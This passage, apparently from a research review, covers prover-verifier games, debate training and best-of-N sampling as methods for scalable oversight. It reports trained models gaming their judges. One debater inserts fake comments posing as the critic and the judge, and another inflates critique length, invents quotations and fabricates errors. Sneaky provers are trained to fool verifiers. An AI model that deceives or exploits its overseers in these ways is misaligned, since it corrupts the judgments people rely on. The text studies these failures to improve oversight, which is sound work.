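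For reinforcement learning, "Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" proves that the average update points in the direction that raises verifiability (the rate at which the verifier accepts the model's proofs) fastest, but leaves convergence to future work. The paper requires the initial verifiability to be "bounded away from 0" but gives no minimum. With the 2,048 attempts per update in its experiment, a starting verifiability of 40% gives about 820 accepted proofs per update, while 1 in 1,000,000 would give about one every 490 updates. The paper suggests using transcript learning to produce a model that sometimes succeeds, then improving it with reinforcement learning.

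### The divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

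After transcript learning alone, a user who relied only on answers the verifier accepted would miss nearly 40% of the model's correct answers but never rely on a wrong one.

Reinforcement learning improved the model without further demonstrations, but very slowly. The paper gives the starting verifiability, the share of attempts that succeed, as 40% in one place and 48% in another. Even from there, the run took four million updates, or about 8 billion attempts at the stated batch size. It lasted more than a month on one GPU, while transcript-learning runs took about 75 minutes. This was a single run of a basic algorithm, so a better algorithm might be much faster.

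Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the demonstrations helped most. The resulting models proved answers for more pairs than they could have using only the number of steps shown in training, so they had learned to do more than copy the demonstrated calculation.

Amit and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which penalizes moving away from the initial model, has since become widespread in language-model training.

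### What demonstrations cost

If a model produces an accepted proof once in a million attempts, it needs about 10 billion attempts to produce 10,000 of them. Demonstrations can replace this search if someone can write 10,000 accepted proofs and the model can generalise from them.

Euclid's algorithm produces divisor proofs with little computation. For other problems, a developer can run an honest prover if an efficient one exists, but then the developer already has a program that solves the problem.

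Amit and colleagues also suggest working backwards from a proof to a problem. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Finding those factors for a given p is generally hard. It is much easier to choose some primes, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. The developer then has both the problem and its solution. However, this procedure determines which problems appear in training, and the model may learn patterns in how they were made instead of a general method.

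In debate, the demonstrations would be honest arguments and valid refutations, which are hardest to supply for the questions debate is meant for. A developer could work backwards here too, by inserting a flaw into a sound argument and training the critic to point it out, but the flaws in a trained opponent's arguments might be quite different.

### Order of play and initialization

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study games in which both the prover and the verifier learn. The prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier tries to answer correctly. In their simplest game, the prover sees a random bit and the verifier has to decide whether it is 1. The prover can send "1" only if the bit is 1, "0" only if it is 0, and a blank message in either case. In the desired protocol, the prover sends "1" whenever it can, and the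 verifier says yes only to that message.

The order in which the players choose their strategies affects whether this protocol is an equilibrium:

- If the verifier commits first to accepting only "1", the prover's best reply is to send "1" whenever possible. Anil and colleagues prove that, in their model, every equilibrium of this kind gives a complete and sound protocol.
- If the prover commits first, it does best by always sending the blank. The verifier can then only guess, and the prover prefers this to a verifier that confidently says no whenever the bit is 0.
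- If they choose simultaneously, the desired protocol is an equilibrium, but there can also be one in which the verifier ignores every message. The prover then gains nothing by sending useful messages, and the verifier gains nothing by reading useless ones.

In all three cases, the verifier chooses its strategy before seeing the question. If it chose afterwards, it could adopt the rule "always give this answer" and would never learn to check a proof.

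When the players choose simultaneously, the starting point can affect which equilibrium they reach. For the bit game, Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the desired protocol as long as every permitted message starts with a positive probability. They also assume that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and they add a small penalty for overconfident verdicts.

A starting probability of one in a million is enough for the theorem to apply, but the theorem gives no convergence rate. It also uses exact gradients with respect to the message probabilities themselves. If the prover otherwise sends the blank, the push towards sending "1" is about 0.7 when that message has a probability of one in a million, and 1.1 when its probability is 50%. With a softmax policy, the push at one in a million would be about a million times weaker. A prover that learned only from sampled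 messages would usually need about a million tries to send "1" even once.

Their experiments also avoid some of this wait because the prover receives gradients through the verifier, which indicate approximately how the verifier would respond to messages the prover didn't send. Language-model debaters that learn only from a verdict don't get this information.

In a second task, the prover tells the verifier where to look for a coloured plus sign in a small image. Pretraining the prover to classify the images sped up learning considerably. The prover's first messages were then more likely to be related to the right answer, so the verifier was less likely to start ignoring them. Too much pretraining made performance worse. Anil and colleagues describe such measures as helpful but not essential.

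### Proofs about equilibria and attempts to reach them

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the result for a verifier that commits first depends on restrictions in the model of Anil and colleagues, such as limiting the prover to one message chosen without randomness. Without those restrictions, being at equilibrium neither guarantees that a protocol is valid nor is necessary for it. They propose a version in which the players can exchange several messages. In this version, if a valid proof system exists, the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first. This equivalence holds only if training minimises the error on the hardest question rather than the average error.

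As with the Stackelberg results for debate, the theorem does not show that training will find such an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day cite an earlier result that gradient methods can converge to the neighbourhood of a local equilibrium if the verifier learns much more slowly than the prover. In Anil and colleagues' proof, the prover is the slower learner, because the proof concerns a different kind of equilibrium. The slow-verifier method also needs a calculation that is intractable when the prover is a large network.

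The experiments use neither this method nor worst-case training. In one experiment, small networks were trained with PPO to tell whether two graphs had the same structure. Verifiers that could question a single prover became nearly perfect, and debate brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple questioning strategy that is harder to learn with two provers.

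In the other experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which checked Python programs that might contain an inserted bug. The researchers trained both by expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

The verifier initially accepted too few programs, both in debate and when trained alone. Training made this worse because it kept only the attempts in which the verifier had guessed correctly. For example, if half the programs are correct, and the verifier accepts 20% of those and rejects 95% of the buggy ones, rejections make up 83% of the examples it learns from.

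Hammond and Adam-Day addressed the collapse in acceptance by replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true answer and reducing the share of replacements over time. This largely prevented the collapse. Under every protocol, it also reduced the share of programs that the verifier always misjudged, with an especially good result for debate. Average accuracy rose for some protocols and fell for others. The true answers gave the verifier examples of correct acceptance that it rarely produced itself, but they came from human-written solutions and test cases, which many debate questions won't have.

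### Training against a deceptive prover

An earlier experiment tried to give the verifier better coverage by training a prover to deceive it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained a prover to play either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. The helpful role earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Both models restarted from their initial weights each round, but the next verifier's training data included solutions from earlier provers.

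Kirchner and colleagues started with models that had been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical data, including human-written proofs, and they trained the first verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when correct solutions are extremely rare. Their theorem assumes that the prover can represent every possible mapping from problems to solutions. For actual language models, they claim only that alternating training can find an approximate local equilibrium.

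Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by freezing them and training new sneaky provers against them with three different rewards. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, two of the attacks kept finding convincing false solutions until round 4. When it had a hundredth, after the initial round no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. This is good evidence of greater robustness to those attacks, but they say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover.

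The kind of false solution mattered as well as the number. One alternative reward put correctness for the helpful role, and incorrectness for the sneaky role, ahead of being convincing. Under this reward, later verifiers did not become consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell their solutions apart without learning to find errors. A balanced dataset can therefore still lack the false solutions that matter most, those that closely resemble correct ones.

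The final helpful prover was more accurate than the initial model, and people with limited time could check its solutions about as well as the initial model's. But it was less accurate than a prover trained only to get the right answer, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a fixed solver to find the answer and trains a second model to translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check. Training was stable, and solutions became easier to follow without loss of accuracy. However, the improvement in legibility was only qualitative, and the paper leaves human evaluation to future work. It also suggests that another possible cause of the tax is that the original prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

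### False proofs that training missed

Anil and colleagues show that a learned verifier can be unreliable if its training lacks adversarial examples. They trained one verifier with a prover that always helped it reach the correct answer, and a second with a prover that always argued for "yes". They then froze both verifiers and trained new provers to fool them. The first verifier accepted every false claim, while the second rejected every one. When the researchers optimised the messages directly, the second verifier still scored 99% on the image task and 100% on the bit task. The image results come from the best of four training runs, so they show that training can produce a robust verifier but not how reliably it does so.

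Even adversarial training can miss rare deceptions. If a kind of false proof fools the verifier but appears only once in a million solutions, 100,000 training examples probably won't include it. A prover that later makes several million attempts against this verifier will probably find it, and the reward for acceptance will then make it more common. Exploration therefore helps the prover find both valid proofs and the verifier's mistakes, unless the verifier can learn from those mistakes too. A fixed verifier with s = 0 has no such mistakes to find.

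Debate falls between these two cases. In doubly-efficient debate, a judge who reliably checks one step acts like a fixed, sound verifier for that step, but a learned critic has to select the step. If the critic points to the flawed step in 1% of debates, even a perfect judge catches the error in only 1% of them. Poor coverage can therefore lead the judge to accept wrong answers that a fixed program checking the whole proof would reject. For many questions that debate is meant to answer, nobody knows how to write such a program.

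## Experiments that train debaters with reinforcement learning

If a critic points to the flawed step in only 1% of debates, reinforcement learning is supposed to raise that figure. Several groups have now trained language models to debate. Their results provide much more evidence about how reliable judges remain as debaters are trained than about whether training finds rare honest arguments, because honest answers were never rare in the successful experiments.

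### Debates with assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages the debaters quoted. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Self-play raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Arnesen et al. knew of only one earlier attempt to do this, and it had failed.

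Assigning sides guarantees that someone argues for the truth in every debate. Arnesen and colleagues also trained the model with supervised learning on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4 before self-play began. During self-play, the debater in training wrote two speeches at each turn. The debate continued from both, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that debater's side. A speech that the model writes once in 100 attempts therefore appears in only about 2% of comparisons, so the method mostly chooses among speeches the model already tends to write.

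After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. But the judge was just as accurate on one-turn debates, where debaters cannot rebut each other, as on two-turn debates. So training probably did not improve refutation, the skill debate relies on when an argument has a hidden flaw.

### Debate training on competition mathematics

In the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, Alice could give any answer. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

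For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random. It plays the debate once up to that turn, samples several responses there, and continues each one to a verdict. Only those responses contribute to the update. If the turn is Bob's, the procedure compares several critiques of the same solution, so differences in their rewards come from the critiques and the judge's noise, not from the quality of Alice's solution.

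This makes it easier to credit the right move, but it doesn't widen coverage in the way Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem requires, because each starting position comes from the current policy.

| Training | Peak validation accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | 4 |
| Alice alone, rewarded by an answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

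Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the single-player baseline and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats multiple attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also used different word limits or prompts. A two-point gain is plausible on this evidence, but small.

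After the peak, the baseline's accuracy declined with further training, while debate's stayed close to its best level. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell which checkpoint is best, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than one that briefly reaches a high score.

Slower learning may explain part of this difference. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A baseline run at the lower rate would show how much the learning rate matters. Slower learning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because debate reached a higher peak than the baseline and validation accuracy was roughly flat from about 40% of the way through training. In preliminary runs, critics with fixed weights did not improve on the baseline, which Kenton and colleagues take as evidence that Bob has to learn alongside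 Alice.

### Finding an exploit is easier than finding a proof

Without Bob, Alice learned to win by adding comments to her solutions that read as if Bob or the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her solutions, and by 60%, in almost all of them. In one example, a problem about the order in which a secretary types letters, her solution included an imaginary Bob who couldn't find any flaws and an imaginary judge who approved of the logic. The real judge then accepted the wrong answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

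This training run explored enough to find an odd strategy and reinforce it until it was nearly universal. Nobody reported how often the initial model wrote such comments, so it is unclear how rare the strategy was at first.

Another experiment suggests why training finds exploits like this so easily. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model rewarded using the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

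For example, suppose there are 10,000 training problems, and a trick that fools the judge on any of them appears once in 100,000 attempts. On average, it will first appear after about ten attempts per problem, and reinforcing it on one problem makes it more likely on the rest. Suppose also that each problem needs its own honest argument, which is equally rare, and that learning one doesn't help with the others. Finding them all takes about 100,000 attempts per problem, or a billion in total. Real mathematical arguments share methods, so the difference will be smaller, but an exploit can still be more likely to be learned than an honest argument that starts out equally rare.

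### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob also found exploits. In preliminary experiments without a limit on the length of critiques, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer texts. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players. In the main experiments, they set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob in proportion to any excess. The limits kept the game balanced but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

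Under the 100-word limit, some of the critic's objections were the kind debate is supposed to produce. Late in training, for example, he pointed out that Alice had minimised an expression at a value that no permitted numbers could reach, and the judge ruled against her. On another problem, he accused her of contradicting herself when she had solved the equations correctly, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the accusation.

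Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even though one of his prompts told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. A different prompt that told him to argue against Alice led to the same behaviour. This is because Bob's reward is the share of judge votes that Alice doesn't get, so he gains nothing by confirming a correct solution. Attacking it would also gain him nothing if the judge were perfect, but an attack sometimes wins a vote from an imperfect judge.

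A rival explanation to insufficient exploration is that critics become dishonest because dishonesty earns more reward. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of Alice's answers are correct over most of training, so a Bob who confirms every correct solution can win at most a quarter to a third of debates. The Bob without a word limit won nearly all of its debates. Sampling more honest critiques would still have led training away from them, because they earned less.

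A developer can distinguish the two cases by having the same judge score honest critiques, either written by people or collected from early checkpoints, alongside the trained critic's usual output. If the honest critiques score higher, training has failed to find or reinforce them. If they score lower, the judge or the rules need fixing, and more exploration would make things worse.

The same problem appears in a concurrent research update on debate training that Kenton and colleagues discuss. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, learned to solve problems from MATH, an easier mathematics dataset, and to criticise solutions to them. The model had nearly mastered the dataset before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Alice's answers became more accurate, but Bob learned to mislead the weaker judge with spurious objections.

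Rising accuracy is poor evidence that the critic, Bob, is honest, because Alice's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse. Her learning depends on the difference between her rewards for correct and wrong answers. Suppose the judge initially accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After Bob learns to exaggerate, it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct answer still wins four times as often as a wrong one. Alice's reward gap has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15, so she learns more slowly but still in the right direction.

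In both projects, Alice could already give many correct answers. Limiting a model's reasoning makes it answer correctly less often but doesn't remove its ability to do so. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reviews both projects, calls debate a promising training protocol but says that preventing exploitation of the judge is an open challenge.

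A weaker judge makes Bob's exploits worse. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to under fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Bob then relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised the judge's accuracy nearly to the level debate achieved with the standard judge. But the rebuttal did not make the debaters noticeably more honest, and Alice used it partly to write in capital letters and accuse Bob.

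### Starting from a prompt to answer wrongly

One experiment appears to directly test recovery from dishonest play. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to deceive the judge with a convincing solution that had a wrong final answer. Her accuracy started much lower than usual, but training raised it to a peak similar to the one she reached with an ordinary prompt, both with and without Bob. By the end of training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems.

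In the single-player run with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues estimate that Alice spent about 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt. She then started to exploit the judge, though more slowly than in the run with an ordinary prompt. They suggest she was slower because her rewards were already high by then, so she had less to gain from exploits.

This result shows that reinforcement learning can undo a bad instruction, but an instruction is a mild obstacle. The prompt tells Alice to solve the problem correctly in her hidden reasoning and then plan where to insert an error. If she follows it, she has already found the correct answer and only has to learn to stop corrupting it. She was also bad at following the prompt. Some early solutions jumped to an answer that her own calculation didn't support, and in one she wrote that she was supposed to be giving a wrong answer.

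The same change also works on every problem, and rewarding Alice for ignoring the instruction on one problem makes her more likely to ignore it on the others. But an Alice who doesn't know the key step of a proof has to discover it, and ignoring her instructions doesn't help her do that. The debater in the prime-number example is in this position, no matter how willing he is to be honest.

The starting probabilities could also be very different. If the prompt lowers the probability of a correct answer to 5%, and correct answers earn 0.5 more than wrong ones, the two-strategy formula for the plain policy gradient gives an escape time of about 20 units, compared with a million for an honest strategy that starts at one in a million. The 5% is only an illustration. But accuracy that recovers within a single run can't have started near one in a million unless something else, such as generalisation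 from other problems, greatly sped up learning.

The prompt also doesn't test exploration hacking, because it tells Alice to give wrong answers but not to protect that habit from training. Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild stress test and leave to future work misbehaviour that a model has learned in training.

They also told Bob to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. Even after training, he kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing him, although Alice's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. Training overrode Alice's instruction because correct answers earned more reward, but Bob's fabrications were already winning votes, so the reward gave him no incentive to stop.

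### Why a critic who knows the verdict may not persuade

Bob's reward levelled off fairly early in the main experiments. The side experiment with an answer key and a frozen Alice suggests that he could have improved further, since he learned to classify solutions well but was slow to learn to persuade the judge.

Poor exploration is one possible cause. Bob may know that a solution is wrong without knowing where the error is, as in an obfuscated argument. Even if he can find the error, he may rarely write an explanation that this judge can follow. Learning to classify solutions gives him no practice at finding errors or explaining them.

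The protocol makes this harder because the judge rules on the final answer instead of the reasoning. A flawed solution can still end in the right number, so even if Bob identifies an error, the judge may have to solve the problem itself before it can rule against Alice, which a weak judge struggles to do.

The judge's noise could have the same effect. Suppose one critique gets a vote for the true verdict 50% of the time and a better one gets it 60% of the time. With eight independent votes for each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, two and a half times the 0.1 improvement that Bob has to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 200 votes per critique. Training can average over many problems, so slow progress is still possible, and Kenton and colleagues did observe slow progress.

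Even good critiques may also fail to change the judge's verdict. The experiment can't separate these causes, but a follow-up could collect many critiques of the same wrong solutions and have the judge score each one hundreds of times. If some critiques are clearly persuasive and Bob still doesn't learn to write them, the likely cause is noise or the learning algorithm. If none are persuasive, people could write clear explanations of the errors, and the judge's response to those would show whether the problem is Bob's sampling or the judge.

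### What the plateau in win rates can hide

The comparison between neighbouring checkpoints, which stabilised after about 40% of training, measures whether Alice and Bob are still improving against each other. At an equilibrium, neither debater could do better by switching to any other policy, including policies that training never produced. A critique that is missing from every checkpoint can't affect any of the win rates, so adding more checkpoints from the same run wouldn't reveal it.

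The debaters may well have been able to learn better policies. The same initial model reached 77.3% accuracy when trained with the answer key, compared with 74.7% in debate, and Bob could classify solutions well. Neither fact proves that a debater could have won more, because the judge determines the payoffs and a more accurate Alice might explain herself less convincingly.

A developer could test whether the plateau was an equilibrium with little extra work, by having the Alice that trained with the answer key debate the final Bob. If this Alice wins more votes against Bob than the Alice that trained with Bob, the plateau was not an equilibrium. If it wins fewer, the question stays open, because some other policy might still do better.

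The difference could easily be too small to see on a chart of win rates. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Then raising Alice's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.3% adds less than 0.02 to her average payoff. Detecting that increase takes about 5,000 debates with each version of Alice if the judge votes once per debate.

Without the word limit, Bob could greatly increase his reward by writing longer critiques. The penalty for long critiques removed most of that gain. If the main runs did reach an equilibrium, it was an equilibrium of the game with the limit, and the developer had to know about the exploit to rule it out. Another exploit that fits within 100 words may still exist that Bob has not yet sampled.

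Roughly a quarter of Alice's answers were also still wrong at the plateau, so Bob always had plenty of false solutions to refute. In the prover–critic game, his incentive to keep checking fades only when the prover is almost always honest. These runs didn't get close to that point, so they can't show whether debate remains stable there.

### Prover–estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with prover–estimator debate, the protocol for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved their theorems. Guan and Hou report that the theory's assumptions do not hold in practice, and they describe the problem as a mismatch between the incentives and how models learn.

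The experiments used QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Arnesen and colleagues also used, and started with 1-billion-parameter Llama models. The prover and the estimator started from the same weights but trained separately. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct, which the prover broke down into subclaims. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge for the lowest-level subclaims, with a majority vote over several checks.

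Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. Every iteration trained the estimator with supervised learning on the larger models' labels for the subclaims. Every fifth iteration also trained the prover with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same prompt, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its calibration error fluctuated without lasting improvement. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its KL divergence from the base model was almost flat, so its behaviour hardly changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and their provers' rewards stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

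Guan and Hou call these failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". That is hard to accept given the limitations they list, which include small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and no direct training on how to decompose a claim. They also say the agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator, but the prover barely changed during training, so it can't have converged to a new strategy.

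Poor coverage in the usual sense can't explain the estimator's failure, because the estimator received labels for the subclaims it had to judge and didn't need to find a good estimate by chance. In one debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, it gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it had access to the passage. This suggests that the model was too weak for the task, the labels were too noisy to learn from, or both. The prover also kept producing new subclaims of uneven quality, which would have made learning harder.

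The most obvious problem for the prover is that it gets so few updates. It is updated once every five iterations, so at most 20 times in a run of 100. With three debates per question, a good decomposition that the model writes once in 100 attempts appears in about 3% of groups, and the penalty for moving away from the base model works against the few updates that favour it. The KL divergence is almost flat, as expected in such a short run, whatever the protocol's equilibria are.

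Capability seems to have been a problem here too. In the same debate, the prover's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The completeness theorem requires a prover that can give correct, stable decompositions. If no 1-billion-parameter model can do this for long stories, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the honest prover's payoff, so the prover's failure to learn wouldn't contradict it.

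The prover probably had a better strategy to find, since an estimator that answers 50% to everything is easy to exploit. Under the original rules, a prover who led the debate to a true claim and called the estimate too low would gain half a point in the final round. Guan and Hou's version of the reward also encouraged the prover to expose bad estimates. Either the prover rarely wrote subclaims it could defend, or the few updates were too weak and noisy to reinforce them.

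Coverage may therefore have failed as well, but the measurements can't show it. The most likely explanation is that the models were weak and there was very little optimisation. Two further experiments would test this. In the first, a developer would sample a thousand decompositions per question from the untrained prover and count those that earn a high reward. If there are many, the problem is the optimiser. If there are almost none, the developer could run the second experiment, training the prover on good decompositions before repeating the reinforcement learning. Guan and Hou recommend a similar check to the first, measuring how coherent the prover's decompositions are before training starts.

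In debates run without training, some estimators failed to give a valid probability, and those failures counted as an error of zero. This makes the untrained estimator look better calibrated than it was, so comparisons with the trained one are unreliable.

### The initial probability of honest arguments

None of these experiments reports p0 for the honest strategy. The nearest figure is Alice's initial accuracy in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, which was slightly below two-thirds. This is an average over problems, and the same average is consistent with very different levels of coverage.

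If the model solved each problem in two out of three attempts, about 96% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, so nearly every problem would provide a learning signal. If it instead always solved two-thirds of the problems and never solved the rest, no group would contain both. A reliable reward for correct answers would then provide no learning signal, and any progress on the unsolved problems would have to come from exploits or noise. Accuracy rose in training, so the actual case lies somewhere between these two, but finding where would require the success rate on each problem.

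Correct answers also don't guarantee honest arguments. Kenton and colleagues point out that their accuracy measure checks only the final number, so it includes solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. There isn't even a rough figure for Bob, because nobody counted how often the initial Bob, given a wrong solution, named an actual error, or how often the judge believed him when he did. He often conceded early on, but that could mean he missed errors or that he was honestly confirming correct solutions.

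Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so one debater always defended the right answer. They did not measure how often that debater argued truthfully, and a debater can defend a correct answer with a misleading quotation. Guan and Hou describe incoherent decompositions but do not report how many were coherent.

To find out whether p0 limits debate training, an experimenter would have to vary it as well as measure it, while keeping the task, judge and budget the same. One way would be to change how many honest refutations the model sees in its supervised phase. If exploration is the bottleneck, models that start with a lower p0 should take longer to learn honest refutations, and below some level they should fail to learn them. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found this pattern when they varied p0 for a rare action in single-player puzzles. None of these experiments varied p0 in debate.

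## Sampling experiments that estimate what a model can reach

A developer can draw many samples from a base model and check them to estimate how often it argues honestly, without training it further. Researchers have mostly run such sampling experiments in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In debate, a judge scores the arguments, so the developer can also use the samples to see which arguments training would reward.

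### Pass@k and best-of-N

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula that describes the wait for an honest argument. Nobody knows p exactly, so Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by drawing n samples and calculating the share of all possible groups of k that contain a correct one. With 2 correct answers among 10 samples, 64 of the 120 possible groups of three contain a correct answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 53%.

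Raising k separates models that have the same average success rate. At k = 64, a model that solves each problem on a tenth of its attempts scores 99.9%, while one that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest still scores 10%.

Success at a large k shows that a strategy is within the base model's reach, while failure only limits how common the strategy can be. If 256 samples contain no success, the success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence), and a training run that draws millions of samples could find the strategy easily. But being within reach doesn't guarantee much of a learning signal, because a strategy that appears on average once in 256 samples turns up in only about 3% of groups of eight.

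Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers below 1,000, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 grade-school problems, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems after filtering out easily guessed ones. Sampling experiments on debate also need to check the reasoning behind correct answers.

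Best-of-N sampling draws N samples and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. Pass@k checks samples against an answer key, so it measures only what the model can produce, while best-of-N also depends on the scorer. If the scorer is perfect, best-of-N accuracy equals pass@N. If it isn't, drawing more samples can make the result worse.

### When more samples make the answer worse

Suppose 5% of a model's solutions are correct, 2% are bluffs that the judge rates slightly above the correct ones, and the judge rejects the other 93%.

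| Samples | Pool contains a correct solution | Judge selects a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 43% |
| 50 | 92% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 13% |

A pool of 100 samples almost certainly contains a correct solution, but 87% of the time it also contains a bluff, which the judge prefers to the correct solution.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove bounds with the same rise and fall. In their analysis, C is the average coverage coefficient of a good target policy, and ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on samples from the base model. With rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most on the order of

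C · ln(1/ε)/N + ε · √N.

As the number of samples grows, the first term shrinks because good responses are more likely to appear, and the second grows because selecting from more responses exposes more of the scorer's mistakes. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is 0.26 for 100 samples, 0.22 for 200 and 0.46 for 2,000. At 10,000 samples it reaches 1 and no longer limits the shortfall. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the shortfall grows about as fast as the second term.

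A small average error is therefore weak reassurance. The judge in the table has a mean squared error of only about 0.02 because it misjudges few samples, but both selection and training against a judge concentrate on those samples.

No method that relies on such a scorer can guarantee a shortfall below ε · √C/4, which is 0.01 in this example. Best-of-N can fail to get close to this limit, even with the best choice of N, unless the maximum coverage coefficient is also small. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which limits the ratio of any response's probability to its probability under the base model. With a limit of five, the bluffs in the table could never make up more than 10% of the output. In a test on grade-school maths, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

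### Searching both sides of a debate

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies the oversight of AI systems, used best-of-N as a cheap stand-in for debate training. The search for each question works from the inside out:

1. A proposer writes 50 solutions, and a critic writes 50 critiques of each. In a longer version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
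2. A judge reads each combination. Its score is the probability it gives to the verdict that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the critic's best-of-m policy favours the critiques with the lowest scores. The solution's value is its expected score under that policy.
4. The proposer's best-of-n policy favours the solutions with the highest values. The experimenters then calculate the probability that the selected solution is correct.

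Changing n or m requires no new samples. In a pool of N options, the one ranked i from the bottom gets probability (i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n. The best of 50 solutions therefore gets 2% of the probability at n = 1, 18% at n = 10 and 33% at n = 20. With rebuttals, building the pool takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model, or roughly $500 per question.

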